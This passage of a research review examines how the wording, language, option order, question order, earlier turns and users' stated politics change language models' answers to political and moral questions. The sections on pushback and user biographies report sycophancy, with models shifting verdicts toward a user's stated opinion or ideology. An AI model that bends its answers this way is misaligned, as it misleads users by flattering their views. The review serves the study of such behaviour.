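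The forced-choice figures have a similar problem. To put all the answers on one political scale, the researchers reverse the ratings of statements from the opposing side, so that a 2 becomes a 4. The open-weight models' average agreement was 4.29 for supporting-side statements and 2.47 for opposing-side statements, which becomes 3.53 after the reversal. The difference is the 0.76 points in the table. On average, then, these models favoured the supporting side whichever side's statements they were rating, but they agreed with its statements more firmly than they rejected the other side's.

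A tendency to agree accounts for part of this difference. The open-weight models agreed with both sets of statements in about a fifth of the combinations of topic and country, and these combinations contributed 38.0% of the gap. For the closed models, such combinations contributed 16.3%.

A better test of whether premises change policy positions would follow each premise with the same policy question, such as whether the country should admit fewer immigrants, and score only the answer. Without such a test, the premise results are good evidence that models build on whichever claim the user supplies, but weak evidence that their policy positions change.

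Supporting-side terms and premises raised the average stance by 0.74 points compared with the survey questions, while opposing ones lowered it by only 0.23. One possible reason is that models move more readily in a direction they already lean. Another is that the survey questions are different questions, not neutral versions of the same ones. If neutral versions scored about a quarter of a point higher than the survey questions, both kinds of wording would have moved the answers equally, by just under half a point. Testing a third, neutral wording of each prompt would show which explanation is right.

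### The same questionnaire in another language

Translating a question replaces every word while trying to preserve the meaning. Like any other rewording, this changes the model's input and can change its answer.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass test. An earlier working paper on the project, *Same Model, Different Politics?* (2026), focuses on English and Spanish and adds French as a robustness check. Its main averages include answers models gave under assigned political identities. The figures here come from the later paper, which assigns no identity in its main test.

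The table shows how far each model's position moved from English to French. Positive numbers mean a move to the economic right or towards more authoritarian social views. The spread is the standard deviation of the shift across the four runs.

| Model | Economic shift | Spread between runs | Social shift | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +4.78 | 1.09 | +4.18 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | −0.94 | 0.78 | −2.41 | 0.27 |
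| GPT-5.2 | −1.72 | 0.44 | −0.83 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-2.5 | +0.31 | 0.30 | −0.63 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Large | −1.31 | 0.32 | −2.04 | 0.38 |

Several of the shifts were far larger than the variation between runs, but they went in different directions. In French, GPT-3.5 moved right and GPT-5.2 moved left. The shifts from English to Spanish were mostly smaller and also differed in direction. Nearly all the models stayed on the economic left and the libertarian side of the chart in every language. Only GPT-3.5 crossed a midpoint, reaching a slightly authoritarian score of 0.31 in French.

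The ranking of the models was less stable. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order on each scale when the language changed from English to Spanish or French. Some of these models had nearly equal scores, so repeating the runs could also have changed their order.

Other evidence suggests that models' general policy positions can stay much the same across similar languages. In 2026, Weeber, Ceron and Padó gave six models 239 voting advice statements in five Western European languages, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues report. They found that answers differed negligibly between languages overall, and significantly on only a few policy issues, such as environmental protection.

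### Disputes between countries

The language of the question seems to matter more when the speakers of two languages tend to hold different views on the issue. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* compared answers across languages on some of its issues and found that the stance reversed in 36.7% of those comparisons.

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked four models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 30 issues concerning China and 30 concerning the United States. They used matching English and Chinese prompts, and another model scored the stance of each text. The table covers the issues about China, such as its response to the pandemic and its control over Tibet. The remaining texts were neutral, apart from a few refusals.

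| Model | English prompts: positive / negative | Chinese prompts: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% / 33.4% | 31.3% / 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 11.9% / 39.7% | 22.0% / 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1% / 34.1% | 38.0% / 14.8% |
| Qwen-3 | 12.8% / 27.1% | 39.0% / 10.8% |

In English, all four models wrote negative texts more often than positive ones. In Chinese, only Llama did. The American GPT-4o-mini changed in the same direction as the two Chinese models, so the effect isn't limited to models from Chinese developers. On American issues, DeepSeek's share of negative texts rose from 19.2% in English to 30.2% in Chinese, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 10.5% to 8.1%.

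Lim and Röttger switched random sampling off and collected one answer per prompt, so they have no repeated runs for comparison. But each percentage covers 9,000 prompts, and chance is very unlikely to explain differences of this size. The percentages describe whole collections of texts and don't show how many individual prompts produced opposite stances in the two languages.

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) covers newer models and many more languages. Chupilkin had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, ten times each. Half of the statements expressed a pro-Russian view and half a pro-Ukrainian one. His balance score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100.

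The combined score favored Ukraine in every language, but by widely varying amounts: −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. Each score is an average of 600 ratings, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian. Users in these languages would mostly get different degrees of support for the same side. Answers on individual statements could still switch sides between languages without the average showing it.

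Chupilkin also scored countries based on their official languages. Countries with more Russia-leaning scores tended to have more favourable public views of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give less aid to Ukraine relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors).

Part of the worldwide pattern may simply be due to models understanding some languages poorly. In those languages, a model may give less definite ratings, which bring the balance closer to zero and make the answers look more favourable to Russia. The score closest to zero was −27.3, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online. This explanation is less likely for the results in Russian and Mandarin, since models are trained on a great deal of text in both.

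### Comparing language, model and wording

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of language, model and wording in one experiment with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten texts in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the texts in favour from those against, then used it to measure where the neutral texts fell between them.

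Language accounted for 62% of the variance between these combinations, the topic for 26% and the model for 12%. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic. Texts in one language might lean further towards one side on immigration but not on democracy, so developers can't correct for the lean with a fixed adjustment per language.

These percentages cover only 12% of the variance among individual texts. The other 88% was between texts that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language. Random sampling explains little of this, because the share was almost the same when the researchers set the temperature to zero for five of the models. The ten prompts differed in genre and subtopic as well as in phrasing. Some of the 88% is probably measurement error too, since the classifier's scores for individual texts correlated at only 0.34 with human ratings, compared with 0.64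 between two human readers.

In a narrower comparison, swapping one neutral expression for another, such as "about" for "concerning", shifted the slant of an article by 0.16 units after a correction for noise. Changing the language shifted it by 0.28 and changing the model by 0.09. By this measure, replacing one preposition can affect the slant more than switching to a competitor's model.

The study doesn't report whether models switch sides, and its scale is relative. The classifier learns from each model's own texts in each language, so a neutral text's score can shift between languages only because the model's arguments for or against have changed.

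### What could explain the shifts

Flawed translations are the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can translate the questions again. Levy Yeyati and colleagues retranslated them with the program DeepL, which worded 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differently from the official version. Of the 13 robust shifts, meaning those that did not depend on a few individual statements, 12 kept their direction and remained robust. Errors in the official translations therefore can't explain most of these results.

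Their other checks show that specific shifts are less reliable than the general finding. When the researchers paraphrased the questionnaire within each language, the economic shift from English to Spanish changed from +2.13 to −0.03 for GPT-3.5 and from zero to −1.47 for Qwen. A second political questionnaire also produced differences between languages, but their sizes differed and their directions were sometimes reversed. It is therefore safer to say that a model's measured position depends on the language than that a given model is more left-wing in Spanish.

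The other two large comparisons are less well protected against translation errors. Amayuelas and colleagues used a single set of translations by Claude Opus 4.7. Other models judged most of the phrases equivalent to the English but flagged possible reversals of meaning in 29 of the 225 translated words that tell the model which stance to take. Changing the language had a larger effect than swapping synonyms, which suggests that word choice alone doesn't explain the differences between languages. Chupilkin checked his translations automatically but did not have their meaning independently validated.

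Another possibility is that models learn associations from their training text. People who write "the Kiev regime" usually oppose military aid, so a model trained to predict text may follow the phrase with arguments against aid. The language of a question could have a similar effect, because the text available in each language contains a different mix of views. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, the highest share among the languages it covers.

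*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a similar difference for models that process images as well as text. Their answers reflected the Chinese state's framing in 16.0% of cases with Chinese prompts and 5.9% with English ones, and the effect was similar across model families. One would expect models from different companies to share this pattern if they had learned from much of the same text.

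Such comparisons can't establish the cause on their own. Waight and colleagues also found that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, but their abstract describes this result as correlational. Stronger evidence comes from changing the training text. According to Chupilkin's summary, Waight and colleagues found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data sets and showed that further training on such material can shift a model's answers. This makes training text a credible explanation for the results in Chinese. Neither POLI-SHIFT nor Chupilkin's own study examined training text, so neither can test this explanation for loaded terms or for the war in Ukraine.

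A model may also infer from the wording what the user thinks or wants to hear. Someone who writes "illegal immigrants" reveals something about their politics, and someone who writes in Chinese probably lives among other Chinese speakers. This explanation is plausible because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that a user's stated ideology also shifts answers. But they never combined loaded terms with descriptions of the user, so their results can't show whether a model is responding to the person or to the words.

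An experiment could separate the two explanations by having a user who describes himself as liberal ask about "illegal immigrants", or by having the user quote the term from a law. If the answer followed the user's stated politics, the model would be responding mainly to the person. Learned associations would be the better explanation if the answer still followed the term. The equivalent test for language would be an English prompt from a user who says he lives in Beijing.

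The closest existing test is a 2025 study by Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe. It varied the language of the Political Compass test and the nationality assigned to the model. Changing the language moved the results about two and a half times as far as changing the nationality did. But the study assigned the nationality to the model, not the user, so the result doesn't show how much a model infers about the person asking.

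## The order of options and questions, and the earlier conversation

A model can answer the same question differently depending on the order of the options, the earlier questions and replies, or what the user has revealed about themselves.

### The order of the answer options

A model choosing from a list may favour an option because of its position or because of the letter or number in front of it. Researchers can detect this by reversing the list. A model that chooses by position rather than content will then switch to the opposite answer.

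Suppose a model supports a congestion charge in 70% of runs when "support" comes last and in 40% when it comes first, and opposes it in the rest. Two users who see the same order get opposite answers 42% of the time if "support" comes last and 48% if it comes first. Two users who see different orders get opposite answers 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4).

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested this in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, using 62 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as democracy, trust in institutions and morality. They put each question to nine models 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of 11 altered forms, a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. All nine models favoured the last option. Kang (2026) reports in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language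 Models with the QQ Equality* that a later version of the study covers 18 models and 334,800 interviews, and that almost all the models show the same preference.

The largest effect in the nine-model version was in Llama 3.1 8B, which chose an option more than 20 times as often when that option was listed last instead of first. This ratio could mean a rise from 2% to 40% or from 0.5% to 10%, and the second would affect far fewer users.

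Larger models were steadier. For Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share of altered questions that produced exactly the same distribution of 25 answers as the original was often above half. For Llama 3.2 1B, it averaged less than 5%. But an exact match is a strict standard for a model whose answers vary at random. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, two sets of 25 runs of the same prompt will match exactly only about 14% of the time. The smaller models' answers also varied more between identical runs, so their low scores partly reflect random variation rather than sensitivity to the changes.

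Reversing the options and paraphrasing the question at the same time caused the most disruption in every model but one. In ordinary use, two people who ask about the same choice will often differ in both the order and the wording. One might ask whether a city should build bus lanes or keep its parking spaces, and the other whether it should protect parking or make room for buses.

### Position or label?

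When Rupprecht and colleagues reversed a list of options, they kept the numbers in ascending order, so "very important" moved from first place to last and its number changed from 1 to 5. Their results therefore can't show whether the models favour the last place or the highest number. An experiment with four versions of the list can separate these two effects.

| Version | First line | Second line |
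|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: Support | B: Oppose |
| 2 | A: Oppose | B: Support |
| 3 | B: Support | A: Oppose |
| 4 | B: Oppose | A: Support |

"Support" is labeled A in versions 1 and 4 but changes position, so any difference between the answers comes from position. In versions 1 and 3, "Support" stays first and only its label changes. A simple reversal, which compares versions 1 and 2, mixes the effects of position and label.

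The labels on the options also seem to matter. *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* gave 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and found that the order and labels of the options governed their answers. A common pattern was a preference for the option labelled "A". That is ordinarily the first option, so this preference works against the one Rupprecht and colleagues found. Which preference is stronger may depend on the model and on whether the list uses letters or numbers.

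### The Clinton and Gore poll

The order of questions affects people's answers too. In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore, then president and vice-president, were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents heard the Clinton question first, and the other half heard the Gore question first. The table shows the share who said yes, as Kang reports it.

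| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led by 18 points when each man's question came first, but by only three when it came second. Answering about one man first seems to have made people answer more similarly about the other.

A simple model of repetition reproduces most of this pattern. Suppose that a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Then

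yes to the second question = r × (yes to the first question) + (1 − r) × (yes to the second question if asked first)

With r = 0.44, the formula gives 60% for Gore and 58% for Clinton when each comes second. The poll found 60% and 57%.

In the same poll, the share of people who gave different answers about the two men was nearly the same in both orders (22.1% and 22.5%), although the individual ratings had moved by seven or eight points. This is called the QQ ("quantum question") equality because a theory that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement predicts it. It holds approximately in 72 data sets, mostly from national surveys. Kang proves that simple repetition also produces it exactly, so the equality is not evidence of a quantum process. The repetition model does overestimate the share of people who give different answers (it predicts 28%), probably because people who trust one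 of the two men also tend to trust the other.

### Question order in a language model

A language model's previous answers can influence its later ones more directly. If it answers "Yes" about Clinton and the user then asks about Gore in the same conversation, the model predicts its next answer from a text that includes the Clinton question and the "Yes". In a new conversation, that text would include only the question about Gore.

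Kang measured this effect in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from historical surveys, three replaced the politicians or groups in those surveys with others, and five were new. For each pair, Kang asked the first question and read the model's probabilities for the two possible answers. He continued the conversation twice, once with each answer written in as the model's own, and read the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying each first answer's probability by each second answer's probability after it gives the probability of every combination of answers. Kang repeated this with the questions in the opposite order.

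The changes in the two "yes" shares (or the equivalent for other answers) added up to more than 30 percentage points for 14 of the 18 pairs, and to less than three for the other four. The total for Clinton and Gore was 74 points, compared with 15 in the Gallup poll.

For one pair of questions, the model had a 39% chance of answering yes to both and a 61% chance of answering no to both. When the order was reversed, it was practically certain to answer no to both. It never contradicted itself within a conversation, but two users who asked the questions in different orders could get opposite answers to both.

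Kang warns against treating these probabilities as if they came from a population of respondents. He classed a pair as saturated if one answer had a probability above 99% at more than half of the points he measured. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated. When he asked the model to answer as an average American in the year of the survey, seven of the eight pairs he tested were still saturated. The 74-point change on Clinton and Gore therefore comes mostly from near-certain answers that switch when the order changes, unlike a change in public opinion in which many people shift slightly.

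Kang ran 13 of the pairs with the answers assigned to the letters A and B both ways, and for eight of them the assignment substantially changed the measured order effects. As in a simple reversal, the answer labelled A always came first, so these results don't separate the effect of the label from the effect of position.

The pilot covers only one model, with 4 billion parameters, so it can't show how larger models respond to the order of political questions. Kang cites a 2025 study by Sandhan and colleagues in which models differed in how sensitive they were to question order in personality tests, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

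The number of questions, as well as their order, can affect a model's answers. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues varied how many items from a personality questionnaire a model saw, and concluded that a model can infer from the items that it is being evaluated. A model might therefore answer a political question differently in the middle of a long questionnaire than in a conversation about something else.

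### How an earlier answer anchors the next

The best evidence on large models comes from Huang and Zhang, who studied what happens when a user asks for an answer again. In the main part of their experiment, models read 240 short, first-person moral stories and judged whether an action was wrong or acceptable. These are not political questions. The data set gives each story a consensus verdict, but the researchers did not treat it as the truth and measured only whether the model's own verdict changed. A separate part used arithmetic, and the two parts together include about 760,000 controlled replays with eleven frontier models.

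Each replay contained a question, an answer already in the conversation, usually one line from the user, and a request to answer again. To measure the effect of the earlier answer alone, the researchers left out the user's line and compared how often the model changed its answer with how often it would have done so if the earlier answer had had no effect.

Suppose a model calls an action acceptable in 80% of fresh runs, but the conversation contains one of its rarer "wrong" verdicts. If the earlier verdict had no influence, the model would switch to "acceptable" 80% of the time. In the experiment, the models switched from such minority verdicts only 53% as often as they would have without that influence, which would be about 42% of the time in this example. If the conversation also contained a written justification for the verdict, the figure fell to between 37% and 40%, or about 30% to 32%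 of the time in the example.

A user who happens to get a model's rarer answer at the start of a conversation is therefore more likely to get it again later in that conversation than in a new one. Consistency within a conversation is weak evidence that the model would give the same answer to someone else.

A written justification protected the answer much less when the user pushed back. Across nine models, it reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only 3.1 percentage points compared with a verdict alone. Much of the protection remained when the researchers replaced the justification with an equally long claim of careful thought that contained no argument, so the length and form of the earlier answer seem to matter more than its reasoning.

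### Two kinds of pushback

Sycophancy is movement towards the view a user has expressed or implied. Huang and Zhang tested it with lines that stated the opposite verdict and lines that only challenged the model's answer. The table shows, for four of the models, how much more often they changed their verdict with the line than without it, in percentage points.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
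|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

GPT-5 mini changed its verdict far more often than Sonnet 4.6 when the user stated an opinion, but less often when the user only disputed the answer. Across the ten models in the main comparison, the rankings for these two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. Rankings were similar across different strengths of the same kind of pushback, with correlations of 0.82 for opinions and 0.88 for disputes. The difference between the two kinds also appeared in a repeat with 80 new stories and reworded lines. A single sycophancy score could therefore make a model look steady because the test used the kind of pushback that affects it least.

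Both kinds of pushback had much larger effects on questions where the model's verdicts were already divided. Huang and Zhang compared stories on which at least four of 21 fresh runs gave the minority verdict with stories on which all 21 agreed. The effect of an opposing opinion was 39.7 points larger on the divided stories, and the effect of a mild dispute was 36.5 points larger. For Claude Sonnet 5, an opposing opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 91.7 points on the ten most divided stories, while Claude Opus 5's verdicts did not shift even on stories where they were divided.

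Even on stories where all 21 runs had agreed on a verdict, an opposing opinion raised Sonnet 5's rate of changed verdicts by 17.5 percentage points. Because most stories were of this kind, they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions influenced most.

Some changes after pushback are not sycophancy. When the conversation contained a verdict the model gave in only a minority of runs, the model often returned to its usual verdict after almost any reply from the user, though a supportive reply made this less likely in eight of the ten models. A person who disputes a rare answer may think they have persuaded the model, when a fresh run would probably have given the usual answer anyway.

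The format of the second answer also affects the result. With yes-or-no questions, pushback made many models more likely to say "no", whether they were asked if the action was wrong or if it was acceptable. "No" means opposite things in answer to these two questions, so a test that uses only one phrasing would count part of this tendency as a change of verdict. When both phrasings were used, the rankings for the two kinds of pushback were more alike than with free answers. The correlation between them was 0.34 to 0.65, depending on how the researchers handled the shift towards "no".

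### Arguments before the question

Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *PReSS*, tested how arguments affect models' answers to political statements. They gave 12 small open models 19 economic statements from the Political Compass, each presented alone, with a supporting argument, and with a counter-argument. The models answered freely with random sampling switched off, and a separate program classified each answer as agreeing or disagreeing. They counted a stance as unstable if it reversed under argument.

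The models that leaned left overall were unstable on 52% of model-statement pairs, compared with 42% for the right-leaning models, which the researchers had created by further training left-leaning ones. Instability varied widely between statements. Qwen2.5-3B kept its stance on about a quarter of them regardless of which of three sets of arguments it read, but often reversed on many others.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the arguments. The researchers created each counter-argument by negating the statement and adding an argument for the negated version, phrased as a rhetorical question. A model that agrees with whatever it reads, or ignores the word "not", would seem to change its position without being persuaded. Small models make both errors, as the tests with negated statements showed. Testing the negated statement without an argument would show how many of the reversals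 came from the negation alone.

The results do fit the pattern in Huang and Zhang's moral stories. Kabir and colleagues asked the models about each original statement 20 times and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. This variation distinguished unstable stances from stable ones fairly well. At best, a randomly chosen unstable stance had more varied answers than a randomly chosen stable one 78% of the time.

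Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024), in *Bias in the Mirror*, asked models to rate their agreement with statements on a scale from −10 to 10, before and after reading a four-turn debate in which two other copies of the same model argued opposite sides. Most of the statements came from the Political Compass, and the researchers added some about misinformation and some that made no sense. In 13 of 14 combinations of model and language, the debate moved the ratings further than paraphrasing the question did. The average shift ranged from 0.28 to 8.82 points.

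It is unclear how much of this comes from the content of the debate and how much from its order. The second speaker always had the last word, so a model that gives more weight to recent text would favour that speaker's side. Giving the model the same debate with the speakers' roles reversed would help separate the two effects. An assistant that reads several web pages or party manifestos before it answers might also reach a different conclusion if it read them in a different order. There is little evidence that isolates the effect of order on political questions.

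### What the user says about themselves

POLI-SHIFT, the study of ten models by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, also tested whether information about the user changes a model's answers. The researchers wrote 2,700 short biographies that combined different political ideologies, races, genders, ages and levels of education. They put each biography before national survey questions that they also asked without a biography. The models answered on the five-point scale.

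In all eight models with enough usable answers, ratings moved towards the side the study associates with liberals when the biography described a liberal user, and the other way when it described a conservative one. Both shifts are relative to the answers given without a biography. For five of these models, the table shows the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users next to the shift caused by loaded terms.

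| Model | Gap between liberal and conservative users | Shift from loaded terms, forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1.48 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.47 | 1.28 |
| Command A | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

The two columns come from different questions, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Qwen's answers to liberal and conservative users differed more than those of any other model in the study, but loaded terms affected its answers the least among the open-weight models. A model that is less affected by loaded terms can evidently still be swayed by a user's stated politics.

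Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects. In the open-weight models, ideology explained between 12% and 37% of the variance left after accounting for the other factors, and no other characteristic explained more than 2%. The models therefore seem to respond mainly to the politics a user states, and much less to characteristics from which they might guess those politics.

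These figures are gaps between averages, so they don't show how often an answer crossed neutral. Refusals also complicate the comparison. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of the prompts with biographies, even after retries, and failed more often with conservative users than with liberal ones, so the researchers excluded it. For the other models, the effect remained when the researchers compared only questions that a model had answered for users of every ideology.

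The biographies state the user's politics far more plainly than most people would, and each conversation has only one turn. An assistant that remembers past conversations might pick up weaker signals over time. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings. In 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' scores on political tests shift with the stated identity of the person asking, and Soares and colleagues found that many models move towards a Brazilian user's declared ideology.

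### What a fair test of context needs

To measure the effect of a line in a conversation, researchers need a control without that line, as in Huang and Zhang's replays. Many older tests have no such control, so their results include answers that would have changed anyway.

Removing an argument also shortens the conversation, so when an argument seems to change a model's answer, researchers can replace it with neutral text of the same length to see whether its content matters. They can also test an equally long argument for the other side. If both arguments move the answer in the same direction, the side each argument takes doesn't fully explain the change.

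Researchers have to test the effect of order by comparing the two orders, because there is no text to remove. They should run each version in a new conversation and, if the options have labels, vary the labels separately from the positions. They can then average the results to estimate the model's lean separately from any preference for one place in the list.

That average should not be the only figure they report, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. On the Clinton and Gore questions, Kang measured how often the model answered differently about the two men under each question order. The difference between the orders was −56 percentage points with one assignment of letters and +92 with the other. These average to +18, which is far from both results.

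## Which questions and which models flip most

Slightly rewording a question is most likely to flip a model's answer when the model is already close to evenly split, so the questions that flip most need not be the ones that divide the public most.

### A simple model of a flip

The following model is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. It treats the stance in one run as the sign of a sum:

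stance = sign of (margin + wording effect + sampling noise)

The margin is how far the model's typical answer to a question lies from its own fifty-fifty point. The wording effect is how far a particular phrasing pushes the answer towards one side, and sampling noise is the random push in a single run. The model supports the proposal if the sum of these three is positive and opposes it if the sum is negative. The order of the options and the earlier conversation also change the text the model reads, so their effects can be added to the wording effect.

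Suppose the margin is 0.5 in favour of a proposal, and the pushes from sampling and wording both follow bell curves centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for sampling and 1 for wording. An average wording gives no push, so the answer flips only if the push from sampling falls below −0.5. That is 1.67 standard deviations below zero, and it happens about 5% of the time. If every user words the question differently, the two pushes combine to have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.3²), or about 1.04, and the answer flips about 32% of the time.

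| Margin | Minority answers when an average wording is repeated | Minority answers across random wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 32% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 17% |
| 2 | under 0.1% | 3% |

A model can therefore give the same answer almost always when a question is repeated word for word, and still change its answer when the question is rephrased. With a margin of 1, a researcher who repeated an average wording 100 times would probably never see the minority answer, although one in six users, each phrasing the question in their own way, would get it.

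Switching off random sampling would hardly help these users. With a margin of 0.5, the share of minority answers across random wordings would fall only from 32% to 31%. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports a similar pattern in four Gemma and Qwen models. At lower temperatures, the models' answers became less random but more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and total variation stayed roughly the same.

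The illustration leaves out neutral answers and refusals. It also assumes that wording effects centre on zero, whereas loaded terms push towards a known side. But it predicts that a question that flips easily under one kind of change should flip easily under others. Two results described earlier fit the illustration. Pushback changed moral verdicts most where fresh runs were already divided, and in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, models with a strong tendency towards one vote switched less often.

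### Controversial topics

Moore and colleagues ran an early test of which topics models flip on. They had GPT-4 write more than 8,000 questions about controversial topics, such as euthanasia, and uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving. They sent each prompt once at temperature zero, so their results concern how answers change with wording, not how they vary between repeated runs.

The post-trained models were less consistent on controversial topics. Llama 3 70B was more than twice as consistent across related questions when the topic was uncontroversial, while for GPT-4o the difference was only about 17%. On the divergence scale, where a complete reversal scores about 0.46, Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

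The choice of questions may exaggerate that contrast. The euthanasia questions cover whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether people could misuse it if it were legal. Someone who supports legal euthanasia could answer yes to both. The women's rights questions, which cover equal pay, harassment, discrimination and reproductive choice, leave less room for such mixed answers.

Comparing paraphrases of a single question avoids this problem. On that test, the least consistent American topics were abortion, censorship, nuclear energy and terrorism. The most consistent included transgender rights and income inequality, which also divide Americans. Public disagreement therefore only roughly predicts where a model will flip, as expected if the model's own margin matters more.

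Moore and colleagues also tested 165 people in the United States, 84 on related questions and 81 on paraphrases. The large models were about as consistent as these participants, or more so. Across related questions, the average divergence was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3. But people could answer only yes or no, while the models' scores came from probabilities, which can show a partial change. The researchers note that this difference probably makes people look less consistent than they are, and the gap shrank with a different measure.

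### Issues that never moved and issues that nearly always did

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, from January 2026, covers nine models and 24 issues, most from Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. The researchers used each model's majority answer to three paraphrases of a direct question as the baseline. They then changed the prompt in four ways: adding an opposing argument, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question, and asking in a local language. In 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs (55%), the stance never changed.

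The table shows the issues at the two extremes.

| Issue | Models that changed their stance, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Whether Palestinians are oppressed; whether the blockade of Qatar was justified | 0 |
| Equal rights for women; treatment of workers in the Gulf monarchies; whether the Gulf's kafala system of sponsoring migrant workers is abusive; promoting democracy abroad; who is justified in the war in Ukraine | 1 |
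| Children's right to make their own main decisions; whether American foreign policy is imperialist; the Aegean islands | 7 |
| Whether Palestinians are entitled to their land; whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring; Kashmir | 8 |
| Whether religion should play a role in social life and politics | 9 |

The nine models all started with the same stance on each of the seven issues in the first two rows. All nine also sided with Greece over the Aegean islands, but seven later changed their position, so initial agreement did not guarantee stability.

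Some of the changes may not be real reversals. The reversed version of "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" asks whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs, and a model can answer yes to both without contradicting itself. This can't explain every change on the issue, because DeepSeek changed its stance on it, and reversing the question never changed DeepSeek's stance on any issue.

The paper's tables also allow a test of the margin model's prediction. In 42 combinations of model and issue, at least one of the three direct paraphrases produced the opposite stance from the others. The majority stance changed under another method in 32 of these (76%), compared with 66 of the other 174 (38%). Mistral 7B flipped so often that it alone might explain the gap, but the figures without it are still 71% and 35%. Disagreement between a few simple paraphrases is a useful warning that other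 changes may flip the answer too.

On seven issues involving countries with different languages, stances reversed between languages in 18 of 49 combinations of model and issue (36.7%). GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands in Greek and Türkiye's in Turkish.

The researchers collected one answer per prompt at a temperature of 0.9 and did not repeat prompts to measure random variation, so some of the changes probably come from sampling. But longer arguments or more paraphrases might have changed some of the 118 stances that stayed the same.

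### Larger models are not always steadier

Larger models flipped less often in several of the experiments described earlier, including the one by Huang and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), an article about the work of Moore and colleagues, reports that the largest models were more consistent than smaller, older ones. The researchers are more cautious in the paper itself. They left out many small models that struggled with the multiple-choice format, and they did not investigate whether their findings hold at every size.

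The November 2026 study *Whose Side Are You On?* compares models of different sizes within four families. Its benchmark contains 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. Five multiple-choice prompts asked for the model's view of a post, such as whether it agreed with the post, supported it or viewed it favourably. The table shows how often the answers to the five prompts matched, with the number of parameters in brackets.

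| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 37.4% (1B) | 36.9% (3B) | 62.0% (8B) |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled versions | 22.6% (1.5B) | 40.5% (7B) | 46.5% (14B) |
| Gemma 3 | 48.4% (1B) | 64.2% (4B) | 49.9% (12B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 54.8% (3B) | 70.8% (7B) | 54.5% (14B) |

Only DeepSeek improved at every step, with or without neutral and unsure answers. Politicians' posts are often ambiguous, which may explain part of the difference from tests that use clear policy statements. A larger model may detect that a post lacks context and answer "neutral" to one prompt and "support" to another.

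The researchers also read 30 cases in which the prompts and two open-ended tasks, a reply and a quoted comment, produced different stances. Of the 90 responses, 22 expressed only weak or qualified agreement or disagreement, 10 dealt with a side issue, 9 cited a lack of context and 5 were refusals. The judge model had misread 3. Based on these cases, the researchers caution against treating every disagreement between prompts as instability.

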